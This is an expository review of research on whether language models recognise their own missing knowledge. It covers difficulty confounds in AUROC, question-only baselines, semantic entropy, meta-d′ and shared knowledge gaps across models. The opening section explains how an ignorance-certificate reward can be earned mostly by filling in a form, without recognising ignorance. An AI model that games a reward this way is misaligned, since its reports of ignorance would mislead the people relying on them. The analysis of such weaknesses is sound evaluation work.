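An invalid certificate earns no reward. Query overlap measures how many words the suggested search shares, in the same order, with a reference list of concepts. A certificate in the right format with any three concepts would earn 0.5 even if its query had no overlap. The model's stated confidence in its ignorance isn't part of the reward.

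On 735 test questions, 99.5% of the certificates were valid and nearly all listed at least four concepts, but the average query overlap was only 0.178. With these figures, the formula gives an average reward of roughly 0.58, about 85% of which comes from format and the number of concepts. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, training raised the overlap with the reference concepts only slightly, from 0.0421 to 0.0436.

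The test can't show whether the model recognises ignorance, because every question in it was labelled "unknown". A model that produced a certificate for any question, even one it could answer, would have done just as well. The labels are also doubtful, because Qwen3-14B wrote the questions by merging pairs from fields such as biology and economics, and Sahoo didn't check which facts the model lacked. Some questions may be difficult only because they require combining facts the model already has.

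Sahoo also trained a classifier that used how much a model's answers varied across paraphrases to sort questions into known, unknown with the model aware of it, and unknown with the model unaware of it. The classifier was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and it recognised only 19% of the questions labelled as known. The reward mainly measures whether the model has learned to fill in the form, though the certificates could still help with planning searches.

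A better test would mix questions about facts the model lacks with easy questions and hard calculations, and penalise certificates for questions where no fact is missing. The reward would then depend on when the model claims ignorance as well as how it words the claim.

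## Testing a score against what the question alone reveals

An ignorance score can look accurate only because it follows the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 200 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and already knows that the model lacks the necessary fact for 40 of the easy questions and 160 of the hard ones. A score of 1 for every hard question and 0 for every easy one would have an AUROC of 0.80, even though it contains no information about the model.

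The AUROC compares each of the 200 questions whose fact is missing with each of the 200 whose fact is known, which gives 40,000 pairs. In 160 × 160 = 25,600 pairs, the missing fact belongs to a hard question and the known fact to an easy one, so the score ranks them correctly. In 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs, it ranks them the wrong way round. The other 12,800 pairs consist of two easy questions or two hard ones, so the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (25,600 + 6,400) / 40,000 = 0.80. Among the hard questions alone, or the easy questions alone, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

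### Holding difficulty constant

An alarm that goes off for 80% of the missing facts and 20% of the known ones, whether the question is easy or hard, has the same overall AUROC as this difficulty label, 0.80, even though the alarm responds to what the model lacks. The researcher has to take difficulty into account to tell the two scores apart.

The simplest test is to calculate the AUROC within each group of questions of similar difficulty. The difficulty label then gets 0.50 and the alarm gets 0.80.

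When difficulty is a number rather than a pair of groups, a researcher can use a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two things are related once their shared link to a third is removed. Let *a* be the correlation between the score and missing facts, *b* the correlation between the score and difficulty, and *c* the correlation between missing facts and difficulty. Then

partial correlation = (*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

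For the alarm, *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.36 and *c* is 0.6, so the partial correlation is 0.384/0.746, or 0.51. For a score that detects only difficulty, and does so correctly 90% of the time, *a* is 0.48, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.6. The numerator is then 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.6, which is zero, so the partial correlation is also zero.

Another test uses difficulty to predict which facts the model is missing, then adds the score to the prediction and measures how much the AUROC improves. Difficulty alone gives 0.80. Adding the alarm splits the questions into hard ones that set it off (128 of 136 facts missing), ones with only one of the two signs (64 of 128) and ones with neither (8 of 136), and the AUROC rises to 0.90. Adding the difficulty label instead would leave the AUROC at 0.80, because the prediction already uses it.

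All of these methods need a good measure of difficulty. If the hard group ranges from three-digit to ten-digit multiplications, a score that follows difficulty can still rank questions within that group. A crude difficulty measure also makes the score look better than it is, because the score can add information about difficulty that the measure missed.

The methods can also be too strict. A fact's obscurity raises both ignorance and population difficulty, so holding population difficulty constant removes some real differences in ignorance. A within-group AUROC of 0.50 means that a score adds no information beyond difficulty on those questions, but the model may still be unable to answer the ones the score ranks highly.

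### Predicting errors without consulting the model

Researchers can estimate a question's difficulty from other models' failures or from the question's wording. A *question-only baseline* uses only the wording to predict whether the focal model will fail.

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) built a question-only baseline for Llama 3 8B. They recorded which questions Llama answered correctly, then used a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to turn each question into a list of numbers. They trained a small neural network to predict from these numbers whether Llama would be right. For comparison, they also trained a hidden-state probe, which is the same kind of network applied to Llama's hidden states.

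On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.888. The encoder, a tiny model with no access to Llama's internal activity, reached 0.826. Most of the probe's performance was therefore available without that activity, and a researcher who saw only the probe's score might overestimate how well the activity indicates what Llama knows.

Some of the encoder's success comes from faults in the questions. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A network can therefore predict many "errors" by learning that answers to questions about people's fields tend to be marked wrong. The type of question can also help predict errors. Llama got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right on Mintaka, another question set, but only 40% of those with numerical answers.

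Seo and colleagues then made the test harder by training on some of ParaRel's domains and testing on others. The encoder's AUROC fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. On Mintaka, they separated the domains and removed yes-or-no and numerical questions. The table includes a third set, Explain, in which the model writes a longer explanation of a subject such as Simone Biles.

| | Text encoder | Probe | One-word confidence | Confidence and probe |
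|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 | 0.890 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.731 | 0.761 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.721 | 0.794 |
| Mintaka, restricted and new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.755 | 0.749 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.629 | 0.854 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.623 | 0.700 |

Losing shortcuts explains only part of the drop in the probe's AUROC. A probe might detect real knowledge in the domains it was trained on but miss it in others, because the model may represent it differently there. Still, the results on new domains are a better guide to how a probe would work on unfamiliar questions.

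The last two columns show results for confidence alone and for a composite score that includes it. To measure confidence, Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. Without this instruction, an answer often starts by repeating the subject's name, so the first token is easy to predict whether or not the model knows anything about the subject. For the composite score, a network takes these probabilities and the hidden state as input.

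Adding confidence to the probe raised the AUROC by only 0.002 on ParaRel's original domains, but by almost 0.06 on new ones. Someone who tested only on the original domains would probably have dropped the confidence signal and missed the larger gain.

Confidence alone sometimes does better than this composite score, which Seo and colleagues recommend. Confidence did slightly better on the restricted Mintaka questions, and its AUROC for Llama 3 70B on ParaRel's new domains was 0.745, compared with 0.708 for the composite. A network that has learned shortcuts from hidden states can make a composite score worse when those shortcuts stop working.

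### Why the contributions don't simply subtract

Seo and colleagues measure a model's self-knowledge by subtracting the encoder's AUROC from the probe's. On ParaRel, this gives 0.888 − 0.826 = 0.062. They assume that the AUROC is approximately the sum of the question's contribution and the model's.

The alarm example shows why this assumption is a problem. Difficulty and the alarm each have an AUROC of 0.80, which is 0.30 above guessing. If their contributions added up, the combined score would have an AUROC of 1.10, but the highest possible value is 1. It is actually 0.90. Subtracting difficulty's AUROC from the combined AUROC would credit the alarm with about 0.10, even though the alarm ranks missing facts just as well within each difficulty group as it does overall.

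The result also depends on the order in which the signals are added. The alarm adds 0.30 when it is the only signal and about 0.10 when difficulty is already included. Seo and colleagues describe their method as a special case of Shapley analysis, a way of dividing credit among contributors. A full Shapley value would average the gains over both orders, which gives the alarm about 0.20. Subtraction always puts the question first, so it assigns all the shared information to the question.

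Subtraction can also overstate how much the model knows about itself, because Llama may extract more from a question's wording than the small encoder can. For instance, Llama may detect that a type of award is obscure, which helps predict any model's failure. The encoder would miss this, so it would be wrongly counted as knowledge Llama has about itself.

The measured gaps don't look like a fixed amount of self-knowledge either. On new domains, the gap rises from 0.06 to 0.13 on ParaRel, barely changes on Mintaka, and falls from 0.15 to 0.07 on Explain. A gap suggests that the probe contains something the encoder lacks, but its size is hard to interpret. A better test would combine the encoder's prediction and the probe's output in one model and check whether the probe's output improves that model on new domains.

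### Questions that no one can answer

Seo and colleagues also criticise SelfAware, a 2023 dataset that tests whether models can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions include "What is a happy life?" and "Do you like to go to the mountains?" Their labels are the same for any model or person, regardless of how much each knows. Classifying them requires understanding the question, and a question-only baseline could in principle do it perfectly.

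This is a strong objection to using SelfAware to test an ignorance score. The dataset is still useful for testing whether a model declines questions that have no definite answer, but a model that can't answer them isn't missing a fact from its weights. Invented names have a related weakness because every model lacks facts about an invented bacterium, so the label is again the same for all of them. A classifier may also be able to spot some of the names by their odd wording. To test whether a score depends on the focal model's knowledge, researchers need questions that some models can answer and others can't.

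### A rule that counts digits

Seo and colleagues studied factual recall, so their results don't show whether a signal follows processing demand. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested this with arithmetic problems. To decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one, they tried semantic entropy calculated from ten of the small model's answers.

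The researchers first used artificial arithmetic problems with varying numbers of digits and operations. On 96 problems, semantic entropy predicted a small Gemma model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830. When they repeated the experiment with the same problems and model but new samples, the AUROC was 0.867.

Then they scored each problem by multiplying its number of digits by its number of operations, both of which simple text matching can extract from the question without a language model. This score had AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830 in the two runs. Semantic entropy, which required ten sampled answers and a program to compare their meanings, did slightly worse in one run and slightly better in the other. The differences were no larger than the variation between semantic entropy's own two runs, so it had no detectable advantage over counting digits and operations.

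Semantic entropy did much better on GSM8K. Pishehvar and colleagues used 250 of its school arithmetic problems, with Gemma 3 1B as the small model and Gemma 3 12B as the large one. Semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.649 for a difficulty measure based on the number of calculation lines in the reference solution. On a separate set of 150 problems, the figures were 0.863 and 0.621. Semantic entropy had similar AUROCs on the artificial problems, so only the comparison with difficulty shows that it was more informative on GSM8K.

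Counting calculation lines requires seeing the solution, so the count isn't a question-only measure. It is also a fairly crude measure of difficulty, since two problems with three calculation lines can be very different. Pishehvar and colleagues also tried predicting errors from the results on similarly worded problems, which is closer to a question-only baseline. This had an AUROC of 0.607, but it used only 150 earlier problems, so a larger set might do better.

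The GSM8K result is good evidence that semantic entropy helps predict a particular model's failures beyond what the number of steps predicts. It isn't evidence that the score detects missing facts, because these problems require little factual knowledge. The entropy may instead show which calculations the model is likely to get wrong. A score can therefore pass a difficulty control and still measure processing errors rather than ignorance.

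Signals can also change direction between tasks. The improbability of the model's tokens predicted errors on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.647, but its AUROC was 0.431 and 0.433 on the artificial problems, where higher improbability seemed to go with correct answers. Adding it to semantic entropy with equal weight lowered the AUROC on these problems from 0.830 to 0.752 in one run and from 0.867 to 0.759 in the other. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest that longer solutions contain more words that are easy to predict, which lower the average improbability even when the answer is wrong.

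### Raw and calibrated difficulty

A *raw difficulty baseline* uses the difficulty measure as the score, so using it assumes that the outcome becomes more likely as difficulty increases. That assumption works for predicting the small model's errors, but not for predicting whether asking the large model will help. The large model helps most on problems of intermediate difficulty, because the small model already gets the easy ones right and both models may fail on the hardest.

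For example, suppose there are 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard problems, and the large model corrects the small one on 10 easy, 60 medium and 20 hard problems. Ranking the problems from hardest to easiest gives an AUROC of only 0.55. Ranking the medium problems first, then the hard ones, then the easy ones gives 0.76.

A *calibrated difficulty baseline* ranks problems by the share of positive cases among problems of similar difficulty. If the hardest questions in a test of an ignorance score are long calculations, missing facts may be most common at medium difficulty. A baseline that ranks questions by raw difficulty would then understate how much difficulty reveals about missing facts.

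Pishehvar and colleagues calculate each problem's share from the other problems of the same difficulty, so that its own label can't reveal the answer. On GSM8K, the calibrated baseline had an AUROC of 0.558 for the small model's errors, compared with 0.649 for the raw baseline. They attribute the drop to noise in the estimated shares.

Part of the drop probably comes from leaving out the problem being scored. In the 400-question example, a hard question with a missing fact has 159 missing facts among the other 199 hard questions, while one with a known fact has 160, so the question with the known fact gets a slightly higher score. The same thing happens whenever a question with a missing fact is compared with a question with a known fact from the same group. All of these ties become wrong rankings, and the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.64, although difficulty is just as informative as before.

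Calculating the shares on a separate set of questions would avoid the problem. Pishehvar and colleagues advise comparing a signal with whichever baseline does better, which gives some protection against it. Semantic entropy still beats the raw baseline by 0.22 on GSM8K, so their main result doesn't depend on the calibrated baseline.

### When the larger model doesn't know either

Pishehvar and colleagues also tried PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure subjects. In a small preliminary test, both models got 72% of the questions wrong, and the small model didn't correctly answer any that the large one got wrong. The researchers concluded that both models lacked the facts and stopped before testing any signals. Passing such questions to the larger model wouldn't help, but searching for the facts might.

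"The larger model gets it right" is a poor label for the smaller model's ignorance. If neither model knows a painter's birth year, asking the larger one is pointless, so the question counts as a negative case. An accurate ignorance score would be high for this question and be penalized for it. On GSM8K, the same semantic entropy signal had an AUROC of 0.871 for predicting the small model's errors but 0.734 for predicting when the large model would correct them.

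The 72% also doesn't measure how many facts the model lacks, because the researchers didn't try other wordings or hints. Even the accuracy depended heavily on the grading. At first, their program kept only the last sentence of each answer, so it threw away correct answers that came earlier. Fixing this raised the large model's accuracy from 12% to 28% and the small model's from 4% to 12%.

### Adjusting self-knowledge for performance

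Comparing different models raises a similar problem. If a task is easier for one model, that model may be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones simply because it has clearer evidence. Psychologists adjust for this with two measures, *meta-d′* and the *M-ratio*.

Both start from *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), which measures how well someone can tell two kinds of things apart. In a test of whether sentences are positive or negative, the hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. Then

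*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give 0.99 − (−0.99), or 1.99.

Meta-d′ is the *d′* that an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by *d′*, so a value of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, also describes a version that subtracts *d′* from meta-d′.

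Dividing meta-d′ by *d′* can reverse a ranking. A model with a *d′* of 3 and a meta-d′ of 2.1 has an M-ratio of 0.7, while a model with a *d′* of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.9 has an M-ratio of 0.9. The first model's confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the second model makes fuller use of the weaker evidence it has.

Servajean and Servajean found a reversal of this kind in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (March 2026). They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 to judge whether a sentence was positive, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been removed from it. Each model answered 10,000 to 20,000 questions per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

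Across the nine combinations of model and task, the AUROC of confidence had a rank correlation of 0.9 with *d′*. DeepSeek judging positive sentences had a higher AUROC than Mistral judging speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio. This comparison changes both the model and the task. When Servajean and Servajean compared the models on the same task, AUROC and M-ratio mostly agreed. The reversal is therefore a good reason not to compare AUROCs across tasks of different difficulty, but it is weaker evidence that AUROC ranks models wrongly on a single task.

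The M-ratio is also unsuitable for most of the questions used to study ignorance. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) originally used it on open-ended factual questions, but the current version, from July, drops it. Open-ended questions don't involve a choice between two options, so there is no separate *d′* to divide by. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options means computing both *d′* and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1.

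Cacioli now divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness by the entropy of correctness. This gives the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that is removed by knowing the model's confidence. On TriviaQA, it was 0.300 for the base version of Llama 3 8B, 0.263 for the instruction-tuned version, 0.206 for Mistral 7B and 0.151 for Gemma 2 9B. The models ranked in the same order by this measure as by AUROC, both on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions.

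Cacioli also withdrew a finding from earlier versions of the paper that less accurate models had more informative confidence. The automatic grader had often missed correct answers inside longer sentences, rejecting 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With better grading, Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its confidence dropped from the most informative of the four models to the third most. The inverse relationship between accuracy and informative confidence became weaker on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions.

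Even a valid adjustment for overall performance doesn't control for differences in difficulty between questions. In the 400-question example, if a missing fact counts as a wrong answer, half the answers are wrong, so the entropy of correctness is 1 bit. Knowing the difficulty label reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the label scores 0.28 on Cacioli's measure. The alarm gets exactly the same score. These measures help compare models with different accuracies, but they don't replace a comparison of questions with similar difficulty.

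### Rating knowledge and reasoning separately

A single difficulty measure combines the demand for knowledge with the demand for processing. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate the two separately. Their 18 scales run from 0 to 5 or more, and each level has a description and examples. Five scales cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. Others cover logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and the amount of work a question takes. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

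GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of these questions, and the rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the ones the group agreed on averaged 0.86. On these scales, the question about the painter's birth year should get a rating near 0 for quantitative reasoning. The long multiplication should get a much higher rating for quantitative reasoning but a very low one for knowledge of the natural and social sciences.

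Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on a scale by plotting its success rate against the level of demand and finding where a fitted curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, so it would get about half the questions at that level right. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature* in 2026, they note that this calculation uses only one model's results. Unlike population difficulty, a model's ability on these scales doesn't change when someone adds other models to the comparison.

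The researchers applied the method to 15 models. Knowledge abilities depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason in writing were better at quantitative and logical reasoning. These patterns are evidence that the knowledge and reasoning scales measure different things.

This only partly separates knowledge from other demands. For each level on a scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions rated no higher on any other scale. A question rated 4 for both natural science and logical reasoning therefore counts towards both curves, and a model that knows the science but reasons badly would get a lower knowledge score. The knowledge scales also cover both facts and the understanding of concepts, so a question may be rated high because it requires advanced theory rather than an obscure date.

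The ratings also make a strong question-only baseline. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using only the 19 ratings and the model's record on other questions. The predictors had an average AUROC of 0.84 for whether a model would succeed, and the one for GPT-4o had 0.88. The average was 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the full text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new ones. So an ignorance score that predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.84 on a similar mixture of questions may contain nothing specific to the model being tested.

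A researcher could test an ignorance score with these scales by checking how it changes when one rating rises and the other stays fixed. The score should rise with the demand for knowledge, because models are more likely to lack the facts needed, and it should barely change with the demand for reasoning. But a score that copied the knowledge rating would also pass this test, even though it would be the same for every model. So among questions with the same knowledge and reasoning ratings, the score should also be higher for those whose facts the model lacks than for those whose facts it knows.

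## When models share the same gaps

Counting digits measures the difficulty of arithmetic well, but it doesn't help with factual questions. The natural control for those is population difficulty, which is how often other models fail the question. But if no model learned an obscure painter's birth year, the population difficulty of 1 reflects missing knowledge, and holding it constant removes part of what an ignorance score is supposed to measure.

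The partial correlation shows how much a good score can lose. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.7 with the focal model's missing facts, and its errors have nothing to do with difficulty. If missing facts have a correlation of 0.6 with population difficulty, the score's own correlation with difficulty is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the partial correlation is

(0.7 − 0.42 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.42²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.62

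If the models share more gaps, so that 0.6 becomes 0.9, the partial correlation falls to 0.39, even though the score is as accurate as before. If all the models lack exactly the same facts, the formula divides zero by zero and the test can't be run.

Controlling for processing demand avoids this problem, because the number of digits in a multiplication doesn't depend on which facts any model has learned.

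### A map of what five models don't know

In the largest study of shared gaps, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (November 2026), Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues collected 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, each with one question in Arabic and one in English. They posed every question eight times to five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, unknown if fewer than 25% were, and weak in between.

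The share of unknown facts ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama 3.1 8B in Arabic. Even in the most popular tenth of the facts, every model had at least 58% unknown.

The Jaccard index of two sets of facts is the number of facts in both divided by the number in at least one. Between models from different families, the index was 0.75 to 0.91 for the sets of unknown facts, but only 0.16 to 0.61 for the sets of known facts.

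An unknown fact may still be in the weights. A model that gives eight wrong answers could still have a success rate of up to 31%, at the 95% level. In the study by Xia and colleagues, models that had missed English words 21 times produced many of them when given a first letter. Aijaz and colleagues argue that the facts really are missing, because for 91–98% of them none of the eight answers was right. They add that a fact the model can never retrieve is effectively missing. That may be true for users, but some of the shared gaps could still be shared failures of recall.

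Grading errors could also inflate the overlap. The automatic grader misgraded 4.6% to 13.4% of answers, depending on the model, mostly by rejecting correct ones. If the answer key lacks a common spelling of a name, every model that uses that spelling is marked wrong. The researchers checked 1,500 reference answers against the Wikipedia text and found no contradictions, so incorrect reference answers are probably not a major cause.

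### Overlap and chance

Large sets overlap a lot even if they have nothing to do with each other. If two independent sets contain shares *a* and *b* of all the facts, their expected overlap is

*ab* / (*a* + *b* − *ab*)

If two sets each contain a random 90% of the items, their expected overlap (intersection divided by union) is about 0.81/0.99, or 0.82. For two random sets of 10%, it is about 0.01/0.19, or 0.05. An overlap of 0.9 between unknown sets is therefore weaker evidence that the models are similar than it looks, while an overlap of 0.3 between known sets is stronger evidence.

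Suppose two models each know 100 facts out of 1,000, and 50 of these are the same.

| | Second model knows | Second model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First model knows** | 50 | 50 |
| **First model lacks** | 50 | 850 |

The unknown sets overlap by 850/950 = 0.89, about 1.1 times the chance level, while the known sets overlap by 50/150 = 0.33, about six times the chance level. Both figures come from the same table, which has a single correlation of 0.44 between the models' failures.

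Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that explains the contrast. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share of questions that both get wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here the share of facts that both models lack is 0.81 + 0.44 × 0.09 = 0.85. The correlation raises this share only from 81% to 85%, but the same four-point increase takes the share that both know from 1% to 5%.

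The real maps follow this pattern. The unknown sets overlapped 1.1 to 1.6 times as much as expected by chance, and the known sets 5 to 12 times as much. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge this, but the title of their study still suggests that models share their ignorance more than their knowledge. Without weak facts, any two models that each lacked more than half of the facts would have to share more unknown facts than known ones.

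However, the absolute overlap is what matters when controlling for population difficulty. When Aijaz and colleagues used one model's unknown facts to predict those of a model from another family, 76% to 99% of the predictions were right. Calling every fact unknown would have been right 4 to 22 percentage points less often. On questions like these, the focal model also can't produce most of the facts that other models fail on.

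### One answer, a probe and a hedge

Identifying unknown facts takes few samples if the right answer is available. When a single sampled answer was wrong, the label based on all eight answers was "unknown" 91–97% of the time. Labeling every fact unknown would have been correct 71–88% of the time. Finer distinctions require more samples. For facts that were known or weak, one answer gave the same label as all eight only 57–79% of the time, and four answers did so 88–94%.

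This saves work when labelling test questions, but it can't provide a signal for new ones, because someone has to check the answer. Aijaz and colleagues simulated a system that answers a question only if a first sample is correct. It cut confident wrong answers by Gemma 4 12B from 90.3% to 1.6% of the Arabic questions, but it has the same problem, because in real use there would be no known answer to check the first sample against.

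Once trained, a hidden-state probe doesn't need the answer. The researchers trained linear probes on 5,000 questions per model, half about known facts and half about facts the model never got right. The probes read the model's activity just before it answered, and at the best layer their AUROCs were 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. Question length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.58, and the subject's popularity at most 0.60. Matching the known and unknown questions for length lowered the probe's AUROC for Gemma 4 31B from 0.89 to 0.83.

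Length and popularity therefore don't explain most of the probes' success, but the type of question might. If models usually get a city's country right but rarely get a minor poet's birth date right, a probe could succeed by telling "where" questions from "when" questions. A control that used the input to the first layer had an AUROC of about 0.5, but it couldn't have detected this. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, which at that layer is the same marker for every question. A text encoder like the one Seo and colleagues used would be a better check. The probes also never had to classify weak facts, which are the hardest to label.

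The models differed far more in expressed uncertainty than in knowledge. The table shows the share of unknown facts for which at least one of the eight answers contained a hedge.

| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

The models did only slightly better in English, so knowing more facts can't explain why Llama hedged a tenth as often in English as in Arabic. This is more evidence that hedging is a trained policy, and shows that the policy can differ between languages. A composite score that includes hedging would need a separate weight for it in each language.

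### Predicting failure from other models

Xia and colleagues compared other models' failures with signals from the focal model, using their task of naming a word from its definition. The first column gives AUROCs for predicting whether the focal model would fail to name the word. The second gives AUROCs for separating its failures on words it recognised in the multiple-choice test from its failures on words it didn't. The ranges cover four models in two languages.

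| | Failure or success | Recognised or unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure of the other five models | 0.86–0.93 | – |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.72–0.84 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Spread of 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.58–0.72 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.48–0.56 |

The other models' failures predicted the focal model's failures better than anything computed from the focal model itself. A simple baseline using word frequency, length and similar features reached 0.60–0.61 in English and 0.73–0.75 in Chinese, where it beat every probe. Xia and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect shared difficulty and aren't evidence of self-knowledge.

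Naming a word from its definition takes little processing, so when several models fail on the same word, they probably lack it or can't retrieve it. Subtracting the other models' failures to correct for difficulty would remove many of these cases from the test. It also wouldn't distinguish words a model lacks from words it can't retrieve, and none of the signals in the table does so reliably.

The pool of models also favours the other models' failures. It has four sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3.1, so every Qwen model is compared with three other Qwen models that presumably learned from much the same text.

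### Failing together for other reasons

Models can fail the same questions without lacking the same knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models on 500 multiple-choice MMLU questions and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what the models' overall skill would predict. Questions that depend on the same missing knowledge should form such a group.

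The strongest group had a different cause. When Ali moved the answer options to new letters, the pattern followed the letter of the correct option (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and hardly followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16). The pattern depended largely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies and so seemed to know the answer whenever the correct option was A.

Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the options in all four positions. A model that guesses with fixed letter preferences has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing. After this correction, only a marginal excess of shared failures remained, and it was no longer statistically significant when Ali kept just one model from each group of near-duplicates. The method would probably miss a modest effect, though. When Ali simulated a second skill half as strong as overall ability,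 the method detected it in only about a fifth of the simulations.

Letter preferences can't explain the Arab-culture results, because those questions had no answer options. But a researcher who estimates population difficulty from a multiple-choice benchmark should rotate the options first.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong, and that more accurate models agreed more on their errors. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code for the programming language Rust, the invented module names had an average overlap of 0.44 between models, compared with 0.16 for other invented items. The study suggests gaps in the training data as a likely reason. A gap explains why a model has to guess but doesn't explain why two models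 guess the same name, which could be due to similar naming habits in the training text.

### The self-specific share

Before testing whether a score detects something specific to one model, it helps to know how much there is to detect. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, propose an estimate. Their September study measured how 12 models behaved under many conditions, including how accurately they answered MMLU questions in each subject. For each model, they calculated the correlation *r* between its results and the average of the other models. The self-specific share is

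1 − (*r* / *c*)²

The noise ceiling, *c*, is the highest correlation even a perfect prediction could reach, given that each result comes from a small number of questions. To estimate it, the researchers repeatedly simulated measuring the same model twice and took the square root of the average correlation between the two measurements. If that average is 0.72, the ceiling is 0.85.

For accuracy across subjects, the average *r* was 0.83. With a ceiling of 0.85, the self-specific share would be 1 − (0.83/0.85)² = 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Blandfort and Pawar report. Without the ceiling, it would be 0.31, most of it noise. By contrast, the share was about 0.97 in tests of whether a model playing an airline's customer service agent would break company policy, because the other models' behaviour barely predicted the focal model's.

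Two models could each know half of the astronomy facts in a test, with no overlap, and still have identical accuracy in astronomy. A share of 0.04 therefore doesn't mean that only 4% of a model's gaps are unique to it. The estimate also changes with the pool of models and the estimated noise ceilings, and Blandfort and Pawar use it to rank their tests rather than as an exact quantity. It does show that average accuracy by subject is a poor way to test whether a model knows its own gaps.

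The models' predictions fit this. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions of their own accuracy had a correlation of 0.43 with the results, and their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.40. In *LLM Metacognition*, Moran and colleagues asked 19 models whether they could answer factual questions and found that one shared factor explained 55% of the variation in their replies. They interpret this factor as a shared sense of difficulty, with a different threshold for each model. But part of the agreement may be justified if the models lack many of the same facts.

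### Testing where models disagree

Keeping only the questions that two models answer differently can isolate what is specific to one of them. In the 1,000-fact example, a score that copied the second model's failures would have an AUROC of 0.72 for the first model's missing facts. On the 100 facts that only one of the models knows, that score's AUROC would be 0, because the copied label is always wrong. A score that depends only on how obscure a fact is should get about 0.5 on these facts, while one that responds to the first model's own knowledge should stay well above 0.5.

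In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues used this kind of test on hidden-state probes. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained several probes to predict whether that model would answer questions correctly. One probe used the model's own activity, and the others used the activity of different models reading the same questions.

On the full question sets, a model's own probe predicted its success no better overall than the best probe from another model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had similarly found that two larger models, when they saw only the questions, predicted each other's success on MMLU about as well as their own. But the models in the newer study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe from one model could predict another's success well by detecting whether its own model would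 succeed.

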